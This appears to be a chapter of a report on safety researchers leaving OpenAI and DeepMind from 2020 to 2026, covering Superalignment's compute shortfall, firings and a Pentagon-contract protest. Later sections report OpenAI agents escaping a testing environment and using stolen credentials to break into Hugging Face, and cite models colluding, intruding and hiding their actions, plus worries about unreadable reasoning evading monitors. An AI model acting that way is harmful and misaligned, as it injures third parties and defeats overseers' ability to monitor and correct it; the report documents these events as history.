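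Some of these details are also more reliable than others. Altman's email and Amodei's memo were written at the time. Stories about who shouted at whom depend on memory, and by 2026 many of the people telling them had a stake in one of two rival companies preparing to go public. Anthropic was also presenting itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors, which gave its leaders a reason to remember the split as a matter of principle, while people loyal to OpenAI had a reason to remember it as a matter of ambition.

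### The leavers had built GPT-3

Amodei's group cared about safety and also wanted to build powerful models, so the split wasn't between people with one aim and people with the other. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao explains how the group combined the two.

After the backflip experiment, Amodei wanted to try learning from human feedback on something more complex than a simulated robot. A language model suited this because people could tell it in words what they valued. Radford's first model, GPT-1, was too weak for a useful conversation about values, so Amodei's safety researchers worked with Radford to train larger models. The biggest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns during training.

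Another of Amodei's teams studied "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. These laws let a company estimate how much better a larger model will be before paying to train it. Amodei, Kaplan, Brown and McCandlish published the results in January 2020, and all four later went to Anthropic.

GPT-3 was the most ambitious use of this idea. Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing 10,000 advanced chips, at a time when a few dozen was considered a lot for training one model. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 at once. Many researchers doubted that this would work, and some argued for increasing the size of the models more gradually. Amodei insisted, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever supported him. The finished model had 175 billion parameters, well over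 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown and Mann were listed first and second on the paper that introduced it.

According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should make its language models larger as fast as possible but not release them immediately. If OpenAI was well ahead, he thought, it would have time to make a model safe before a less careful rival built one. This argument depends on OpenAI's work being secret or hard to copy. But GPT-3 encouraged others to follow, and Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of it. Geoffrey Irving had already been arguing for this at DeepMind, using a memo on the benefits of larger language models that he had brought from OpenAI.

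Christiano was more critical of the speed. He thought that OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer and had not taken the downsides of this seriously enough. He often heard people at the company defend the speed by citing "hardware overhang". If researchers develop AI slowly while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, then once they know how to build a powerful system they can suddenly run it on an enormous scale. Faster research would make that jump smaller. Christiano accepted that the effect was real, and thought its benefit outweighed the loss of the extra work that the small safety community of the time could have done with a few more years. But he thought other downsides were larger still, including the loss of time for this community to grow.

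The two accounts are in some tension, because Christiano connected many departures with resistance to decisions that sped up AI, but Amodei, who led the departing group, had argued for building GPT-3 as fast as possible. The accounts may refer to different decisions. Someone can favour training a large model quickly and still object to selling it or advertising what it can do, and OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 soon after announcing it in May 2020. Objecting to the sale would fit Amodei's plan to build early and release late, though it is unconfirmed that this was why he left. Staff who wanted slower progress would not necessarily have had Amodei's support.

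### The argument over the seven alignment researchers

When Christiano left, the future of OpenAI's alignment work looked doubtful from outside. One reader of *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* had already become more pessimistic about the company's effect on AI risk after Olah and Clark left, and was waiting to see what Christiano and his team would do. Most of Christiano's team stayed at OpenAI.

Hilton counted four stayers among the seven people named on a paper about training models to summarise text. Christiano was one of the three who left. If he is excluded because he was the leader, four of the other six had stayed, or 67 per cent.

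Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the figures were literally true but would mislead readers. As he understood it, many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety and then worked in various jobs, including engineering. They disagreed strongly with the leadership, mostly about safety, and became less hopeful about doing safety research at OpenAI once Amodei was leaving. Some followed him to Anthropic, while others went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, or set up on their own. Habryka had heard that Amodei took two of OpenAI's four best engineers, but he didn't know the details and said he might be "totally wrong".

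Lempel, who made the more precise objection, agreed that nobody on the team had left for Anthropic, but argued that a head count gives a junior researcher the same weight as the person who sets the team's direction. By early 2021 the team had lost Christiano, who led it, Daniela Amodei, who oversaw it, and Dario Amodei, who had helped with its research and co-written the summarisation paper. OpenAI had also lost Olah, as well as Henighan, who seems to have worked on safety in another group.

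Hilton and Lempel can both be right because they were answering different questions. Hilton's figures show that most of the alignment researchers did not go to Anthropic, but the departures Lempel names show that OpenAI lost its safety leadership. A team can keep most of its researchers while losing everyone who protected its budget and argued for it in meetings with the chief executive. For the people who remained, losing those leaders may have mattered more than losing another fellow researcher.

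Lempel's names don't give a reliable retention rate. Adding the two Amodeis, Olah and Henighan to the original seven gives 11 people, of whom four stayed, or 36 per cent, but all four of the people added had left. A fair count would also include the several members of Olah's team who stayed at OpenAI and everyone else on the safety teams at the end of 2020. Lempel himself pointed out that he had recorded new hires less carefully than departures. He also warned that he didn't know why the people on his list had left, and that they didn't necessarily have any complaint about safety.

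The two sides also disagreed about how well OpenAI had made up for the departures. Hilton's figure of 30 alignment researchers in 2022 included people working on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and WebGPT, which searched the web to answer questions. Habryka regarded both mainly as ways of making models more capable, and put the real number at around 10 full-time researchers. Hilton, who had led WebGPT, answered that he had wanted to explore how people could supervise more capable systems and make them truthful.

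By Hilton's classification, OpenAI had about four times as many alignment researchers in 2022 as the Reflection team had at the split. By Habryka's, it had only a few more. Hilton knew the projects and the people far better than Habryka did, but Habryka reasonably argued that a company would have paid for work like InstructGPT whether or not it worried about AGI, because customers want a model that does what they ask. The same research can serve both safety and commercial purposes, so neither total is obviously wrong.

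In December 2023 Hilton wrote that his main regret about the post was bringing up Anthropic. He had wanted to show that OpenAI had kept its capacity for alignment research, and could have done so without mentioning the split. By March 2026 he had become much more critical of his former employer, and warned readers of *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that its leaders tended to make misleading statements. He has not withdrawn his original figures, which counts in their favour because he no longer has any wish to flatter OpenAI.

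OpenAI did recruit people who cared about alignment. Besides Jan Leike, Lempel named Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind's safety team, and Daniel Kokotajlo. Ngo and Kokotajlo both worked on the future of AI within OpenAI's policy group. Sutskever, who had stayed when Amodei left, was spending half his time on safety by August 2022.

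## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the departures from 2024 on

Jan Leike took over OpenAI's alignment work in early 2021. By July 2023 his group had grown, one of the company's co-founders was leading it with him, and OpenAI had publicly promised it computing power. OpenAI named the new team Superalignment and closed it ten months later, after both leaders resigned. By August 2024 nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left the company, according to a former employee. OpenAI has since hired other safety staff, but it has also closed two more teams with a safety role, and around the start of October 2026 it fired three safety researchers.

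### The plan for Superalignment

Leike's alignment team had trained models on human feedback, trained models to help people evaluate other models, and worked towards models that could do alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The Superalignment team hoped to succeed mainly through automated research.

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave their reasons for starting the team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. They can easily see whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but they could not reliably check the work of a system much more intelligent than they are. Leike and Sutskever thought such a "superintelligence" could arrive within the decade and might even cause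 human extinction. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems.

The Superalignment team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on an enormous scale to work on aligning stronger systems. This would help only if the automated researcher was trustworthy, so the team planned to use AI to help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone, and to study how models behave on tasks that nobody can check. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network, and train some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether its tests caught them.

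*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that in December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The experiments were a small-scale version of the problem people would face in controlling a superintelligence.

All of this needed a great deal of computing power, or "compute". An automated researcher gets more done when it runs on more chips, so a team short of compute could not carry out the plan, however good its staff were.

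Leike said that most of his earlier team had joined Superalignment, and researchers from other parts of OpenAI joined too.

### The promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, a commitment potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike wrote on Twitter at the time that 20% was "not a small amount".

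The promise was loosely worded. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The words "to date" based the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total whenever OpenAI bought more chips. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet", but it promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and it expected other teams to work on the problem too.

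About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never kept the promise. The team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and its share never came close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 total. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

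*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a 2026 *New Yorker* report by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on the shortfall in the team's compute. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

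The percentages alone don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. If it had meant to spread the compute evenly over four years, Superalignment could have expected 5 per cent of the July 2023 total each year. One to two per cent of current compute would have matched that if the company's total had grown to between 2.5 and 5 times its July 2023 level. Murati's reported answer is harder to reconcile with the promise, because she could have told Leike if OpenAI was on schedule or planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. Whether the company later spent the promised compute on other alignment work is unconfirmed.

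OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After Leike criticised the company publicly, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. In their reply, as reported, they did not defend the company's record on the 20 per cent. OpenAI disputed the researchers' belief, reported in *The New Yorker*, that it had kept its better hardware for work that made money. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

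In the spring of 2023 Altman talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but he then backed an in-house team instead. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the new team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". This suggests that the team, with its promised compute, persuaded some people to stay who might otherwise have left, though it could do so only while they believed that the compute was coming.

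### What the board crisis changed

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Employees revolted, Sutskever said he regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several others then left the board.

In practice, Superalignment lost one of its two leaders. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never came back to work and had no role in directing the team, although according to some reports he was still running it remotely. The sources also said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. OpenAI's alignment researchers had lost their senior allies once before, when Dario and Daniela Amodei left in 2020.

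Five of the sources said the compute problems got worse after the crisis. Another disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be accurate, since a shortage can get worse. But if the shortage began before November, OpenAI can't have limited the team's compute only to punish Sutskever for his vote.

The crisis also led some safety staff to lose trust in the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that the company had removed three board members who focused on AGI safety. "That sort of sealed the deal," he said. He had been thinking about leaving before the crisis and regretted not having gone sooner. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified in 2026 that she had worried because the new board members lacked their predecessors' safety experience (The Mendocino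 Voice, 2026).

About 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe apparently did not sign, although Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left by the end of May 2024. This pattern may overstate the link between doubts about Altman and leaving, because Transformer checked only people who had already left and would have missed anyone who refused to sign but stayed.

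### The resignations and dismissals of 2024

| Left | Person | Work at OpenAI | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders | Superalignment | Concern that OpenAI put products first |
| March | Ryan Lowe | Alignment | Unconfirmed |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | Dismissed over an alleged leak, which he disputed |
| April | Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment | Dismissed over an alleged leak |
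| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
| April | Cullen O'Keefe | Policy research | Unconfirmed |
| May | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist; co-led Superalignment | A project that mattered to him personally |
| May | Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Safety had come second to products |
| By late August | Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | AGI safety | Unconfirmed |
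| August | John Schulman | Co-founder; alignment research | To concentrate on alignment and hands-on research |
| October | Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness | Independence and freedom to publish |
| End of year | Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness | OpenAI closed her team |

The reason given for Saunders's departure comes from Memorandum's newsletter article *AI's Safety Brain Drain*, published two years after he left. Kokotajlo gave his own reason when he resigned, writing that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time AGI arrived. He gave up his equity to be free to criticise the company.

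OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April, reportedly for leaking information. That June, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive information. He also said OpenAI had told him that a major reason for his dismissal was an earlier memo, shared with board members, in which he warned that the company was badly protected against theft of its secrets. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Izmailov's account is unconfirmed.

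Sutskever announced on 14 May that he was leaving, and Leike posted "I resigned" within hours. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Sutskever, by contrast, praised OpenAI's leaders and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". This is hard to reconcile with his actions six months earlier, when, according to *The New Yorker*, he had compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages to persuade the board that Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI. He may have changed his mind or wanted a quiet exit. He later founded his own company to work on safe AI.

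Leike explained his departure on 17 May, the day after his last day at work, in posts reported by CNN (2024). He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time and had reached a "breaking point". The forum thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* also quotes him as saying that much more of the company's effort should go into security, monitoring and preparing for the next models. Instead, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources supported his account of the compute shortage. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

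Schulman also went to Anthropic, in August, but he didn't repeat Leike's complaint. He wrote that he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and he described the company's leaders as committed to investing in it. As a co-founder he had reasons to be polite, but he didn't need to defend the company on the point Leike had attacked. His statement is decent evidence that someone could leave for Anthropic that summer because they preferred the work there.

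Uesato had previously left DeepMind's safety team, so he counts as a departure from both companies.

### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He described "a slow and steady exodus" during 2024 and said, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

These figures give a cohort retention of 53 per cent over at most the first eight months of the year. The Reflection team had kept 57 per cent of its members over about 20 months, so OpenAI was now losing a similar share of its safety staff in less than half the time. Both of Kokotajlo's numbers are approximate, and if each was off by up to two people, the true rate could have been between 44 and 64 per cent.

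Kokotajlo's estimate was his own tally, and he had left in April, so he presumably learned of the later exits from friends who were still there. The names that journalists had reported by then fit his estimate well. Goldman named ten people, including Sutskever and Leike. Adding Saunders, Lowe, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov makes 14, exactly the loss that Kokotajlo's figures imply. Adding Kokotajlo himself and O'Keefe, who worked on governance and policy, makes 16. Kokotajlo didn't publish a list of his original 30, so nobody can say whether all of these people were on it, but he clearly wasn't exaggerating the number of departures by much.

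His explanation of why they left is weaker. He said he could not speak for all of them, and suspected that most shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it. Schulman's statement, at least, did not fit that explanation.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not confirm or dispute the count.

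In May, Transformer had instead checked how many of the contributors to OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of a Superalignment grants programme were still at the company. Of the ten contributors, excluding administrative and communications staff, only three remained: Aleksander Madry, Collin Burns and Nat McAleese. Burns had also left by late August. The list is too small to give a retention rate for safety researchers, and it also included the heads of OpenAI's nonprofit and social-impact work. But it suggests that the losses were heaviest among people close to Superalignment's leaders.

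When OpenAI closed Superalignment in May, about 25 people were left on the team. Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov had left since February. If nobody joined during that time, the team had lost five of about 30 members, or about 17 per cent. Eight more AGI safety researchers, some of them perhaps from other teams, had left OpenAI by late August, so most of the departures came after the leaders resigned and the company broke up the team.

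OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's remaining members into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for this, although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can find its faults earlier and may have more say over how it turns out, but they can also end up spending all their time on the next product. Kokotajlo said some former Superalignment staff were allowed to continue similar projects on their new teams.

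### Two more teams close

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years. The team advised on how OpenAI and the rest of society should prepare for AGI. Brundage was one of the company's longest-serving advocates of caution, but his team mostly did policy research, so neither he nor the team belongs in a count of technical safety staff.

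He wrote that the limits on what he could publish had become too tight, and that people often dismissed the industry's warnings about AI as hype. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and said OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He also encouraged people to keep working at OpenAI. The company offered him money, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent research, but he hesitated to accept because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

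Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested a more ordinary reason for Brundage's departure. Senior policy people whom OpenAI had hired from government and politics had gradually taken over parts of his job. His economics team had also just gone to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Meyer called this a possible "final straw", though Brundage didn't mention it in his post. Brundage had been among the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return, so his departure is hard to attribute to a grudge from the board crisis.

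When Brundage left, OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team and divided its staff among other teams. Campbell, who was on the team, could look for another job within the company but did not find the opportunities she wanted. She testified that she heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her team and Superalignment. Kahn had reported the end of Superalignment in May of that year, and his date is more reliable because he was writing within days of it.

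Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that team about 16 months later and moved its seven members to other jobs in the company. OpenAI had then closed three teams with some responsibility for preparing for powerful AI in less than two years. After each closure, researchers had to choose between a new job at OpenAI and one elsewhere.

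In February 2026, OpenAI also lost staff for reasons that had little to do with technical safety. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that a company holding people's most private conversations would learn to manipulate them, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI also dismissed a vice-president of product policy after disagreements about a proposed "adult mode". Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, left that company in the same week, warning that "the world is in peril".

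### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least four people with safety jobs left OpenAI in the next three months.

David Robinson resigned and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. Murati had defended this practice in December 2020, when Amodei left. Robinson argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", which a company can tolerate only while they are small. He wanted AI laboratories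 to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

OpenAI responded that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Like Leike, Robinson blamed the company's culture, but he had seen many more products launch and could point to an actual accident.

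Around the same time, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak worked on safety and the other two on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI, and Balesni had put the chance that it would kill everyone at more than 10 per cent.

Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on monitorability, overseers' ability to read a model's reasoning and notice when it plans to misbehave. They feared that new kinds of models would reason in a form that people can't read. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had let METR's investigators work in its offices for six days, and METR published its findings in late August.

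OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI-safety organisation. Korbak responded that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard had then walked him out. He said the only reason he was given, without details or anything in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning about monitorability.

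Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He thought this implied that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with executives and board members. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's less monitorable models. They wrote that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and had told an executive about it.

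OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but didn't say what the breach was. They insisted that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also promised to meet two of the letter's requests by bringing in outside safety assessors and supporting an industry-wide commitment to monitorability.

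Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has made a serious accusation without describing it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's past conduct. His post also includes Korbak's public statement that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated his open criticism, at least for a time. This makes it somewhat less likely that the company fired him for his opinions alone, but it doesn't rule out a dispute over how much he told METR.

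The case clearly resembles Aschenbrenner's. In 2024 and again in 2026, OpenAI accused safety researchers of giving information to outsiders, and they answered that they had been careful and were doing normal research. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Safety researchers often need to show their work to people at other organisations, so a company that is strict about secrecy will probably clash with them more often than with its other staff.

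Korbak, Balesni and Wang did not choose to leave, but their dismissals lower OpenAI's retention just as resignations would. The dismissals may also affect whether others choose to stay. The letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, although AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quoted the company as insisting that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

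### Who stayed and who joined

About 16 of the 30 people Kokotajlo counted were still at OpenAI in August 2024, and some had continued much the same research. McAleese was still there in May. Madry also stayed, although OpenAI removed him from a senior safety role in July.

Achiam is the clearest case of someone who stayed. When Mission Alignment closed, he changed jobs within OpenAI rather than leaving. In May 2026, as the company's chief futurist, he testified that at a staff meeting in February 2018 he had criticised Elon Musk's hurry to build AGI, according to The American Bazaar (2026). He had therefore been connected with OpenAI for at least eight years, almost as long as Krakovna had been at DeepMind, and had been willing to argue about safety with the company's main funder.

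OpenAI also kept hiring. Zico Kolter, an academic who works on AI security, joined the board in August 2024, within weeks of Schulman's exit. In February 2026 the company recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparations for severe risks. By then it employed about 200 people on safety by Kolter's count, several times the 30 that Kokotajlo counted before Superalignment closed. Most of the difference may come from Kolter's much broader definition of safety work. Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on the risks of AGI, and no comparable figure for 2026 is known.

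## The resignations from DeepMind's safety team in 2026

At least three researchers left DeepMind's technical safety team in the summer of 2026 and publicly explained why. Alex Turner resigned in June over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai announced in September that they had left, and both warned that AI was advancing too fast for safety research to keep up. None of the three is known to have joined a rival AI company. They did not co-write the 2017 gridworlds paper, so their departures don't change how many of its eight authors stayed.

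| Person | Left | Time at DeepMind | Next | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | 9 June | More than two years | Independent research | Google's Pentagon contract |
| Josh Engels | About 22 August | Unconfirmed | METR | The stakes of AI development |
| Bilal Chughtai | Possibly July; announced 14 September | Under five years | Helping more people work on AI risk; employer unconfirmed | AI advancing faster than alignment research |

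### Turner and the Pentagon contract

Turner's dispute with Google began over immigration enforcement. In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot and killed at least two people. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner wrote that he thought it was wrong for Google to sell cloud services to the parts of the department involved. Google's position was that immigration agents were using commercially available services.

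By late February, Turner had a second and larger concern. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner thought a limit to lawful uses offered little protection, because it would still allow autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision, and because Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI could profile people on a large scale. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

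Turner doubted that Google would care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned. He thought it would care about losing one person who was very hard to replace, and he settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the safety team's executive sponsor.

About 250 employees signed Turner's private petition asking Dean to intervene. In March, Dean and 18 people from DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had prompted eight of the 18 to sign. *The New York Times* reported that the Google signatures made some US officials more wary of relying on the company. This was probably the campaign's largest effect, and it lasted only a few weeks.

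Turner also used his holidays to write a 25-page counter-proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon. It ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for the cloud division that sells them. The body could delay a deal by at most 10 days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but the company would have to tell all its AI staff in a yearly report. Turner wanted to make it awkward for Google to abandon its rules quietly, as he believed it had done before.

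Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. They sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but the senior staff never replied.

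In late April, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Turner considers Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's because the limits on what the military "should not" do are not binding. Google didn't announce the contract to its staff, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 pm.

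Hundreds of employees signed an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan reports more than 580 signatures and dates the letter after the deal, while Turner, who signed it, says over 600 people had already asked Pichai to refuse when the news came out. Turner is probably right about the order, since he was involved at the time.

"Once Google signed the Pentagon deal, I just couldn't do any more work," Turner wrote. He left without another job, having declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. But he had been wondering since February whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, and thought he would have stayed only a few more months without the contract. The contract may therefore have affected the timing of his departure more than the decision to leave.

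Turner's main objection was to weapons and surveillance, and he did not accuse DeepMind of neglecting alignment research. He did link the two subjects, though. Google's staff can't read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception on a classified network, and Turner doubted that the military would have trained people to do it instead. A model with harmful goals would then be weakly supervised and close to important decision-makers and infrastructure. This is a serious safety argument, but his account of why he left is mostly about the killings in January and Google's broken promises. His exit counts as a departure from the safety team, but it is poor evidence about research conditions there.

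### The argument about a seat at the table

Hassabis had told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" so that he could help decide safety issues. Turner replied that Hassabis had held such a seat throughout, but employees with ethical objections still hadn't won any binding terms. Turner also inferred from the contract that Dean had never threatened to resign.

That inference is shaky. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, so Google could only sign without them or walk away. Readers can't tell from the contract how hard anyone argued for walking away. Still, the senior people who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons failed to stop a deal that permits them. Turner also acknowledges that Google had apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which suggests that objections sometimes succeed there.

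Google has apparently not replied to Turner in public. Hassabis had earlier defended the company's revised AI principles, which he helped to announce in February 2025. The revision dropped the 2018 commitments not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis nevertheless said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", and argued that Google had to work with democratic governments. Under the new principles, Google weighs benefits against harms in each case. Turner objected that a company under pressure can always persuade itself that the benefits are larger.

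Most of the protesters stayed. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and wrote that he was "incredibly ashamed" of his association with the laboratory. In May a group of London staff began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI laboratory. The union gave employees who didn't want to resign another way to put pressure on Google. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, and a spokesperson said the company would negotiate in good faith. Google and the union were soon arguing about which staff the union should cover.

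### Engels and Chughtai

On 12 September, Engels posted that he had left DeepMind's AGI safety team three weeks earlier for METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He has not linked his departure to the Pentagon. He had liked working at DeepMind, and he declined job offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express (2026) quotes him as seeing a "terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years".

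Raj quotes more of Engels's reasoning in *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'*. Engels wrote that AI companies plan to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. He feared that the result could be catastrophic if the first systems were misaligned. He thought current systems were becoming less aligned, and pointed to recent cases in which models had colluded, broken into companies and hidden what they had done. These cases worried him because companies were about to rely on similar systems to build the next ones, though he didn't consider the incidents themselves very dangerous.

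At METR he plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether existing safeguards are good enough. ASAT works on closely related questions, so he is staying in the same field. The high stakes he cited are a good reason to work on AI safety, but they don't explain why he left DeepMind, where he was already doing that. He may have wanted to judge several companies' models from outside, which METR's work would let him do, but this is unconfirmed.

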